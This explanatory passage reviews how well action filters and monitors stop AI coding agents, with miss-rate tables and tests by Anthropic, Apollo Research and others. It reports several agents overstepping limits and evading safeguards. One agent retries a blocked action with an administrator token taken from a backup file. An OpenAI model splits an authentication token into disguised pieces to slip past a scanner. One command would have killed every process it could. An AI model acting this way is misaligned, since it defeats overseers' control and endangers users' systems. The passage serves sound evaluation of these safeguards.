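But an agent can also respond to a block by trying the same action again. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, some of them with a fixed gate in front of destructive operations. The gate denied one agent seven times as it tried to clear a calendar lock with different credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent then openly reported what it had done. Such attempts were rare, since the gate denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps.

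That gate worked because it refused the operation whatever credential the agent used. If a filter missed 17% of such attempts independently, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of seven got through. Stopping the agent after three attempts would reduce this to 43%. The real figures would probably be lower, because errors on similar attempts are rarely independent.

### Who ran the test?

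Most of these results come from the people who built the filters. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that those without peer review were concentrated in a few areas, including filters that act while an agent runs. They recommend giving less weight to conclusions in these areas.

Claude Code's auto mode has been tested in more ways than the other filters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several of these tests, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by outsiders.

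| Test cases | Who ran the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers | a research firm, for Anthropic | 11% |
| synthetic attacks, after improvements to the filter | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | outsiders | 81% |

The study with paid testers compared the filter with people by showing each tester one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 requests. This is good evidence that routine clicking is a weak filter, but it is less informative about careful review, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic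 still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the filter, shared some of its successful attacks and tested again after Anthropic had made changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved filter caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the changes did more than fix known failures.

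Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so we can learn little about the filter from this test. A filter's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

In the outside stress test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The tasks placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't, so the 81% should not be taken as an estimate of how often the filter fails in ordinary use.

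In the test, the classifier missed 64 of the overreaching actions that reached it, a miss rate of 70.3%. Another 51 never reached it because the software allows some kinds of action without a check, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

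### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of what a filter can miss when it checks single actions. During internal use, a model built to work for long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole token.

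OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity. It didn't publish rates of missed harm or false blocks. The model didn't necessarily misbehave the same way during a replay, so some situations may not have tested the monitor.

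One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage, but only because it timed out before it ran.
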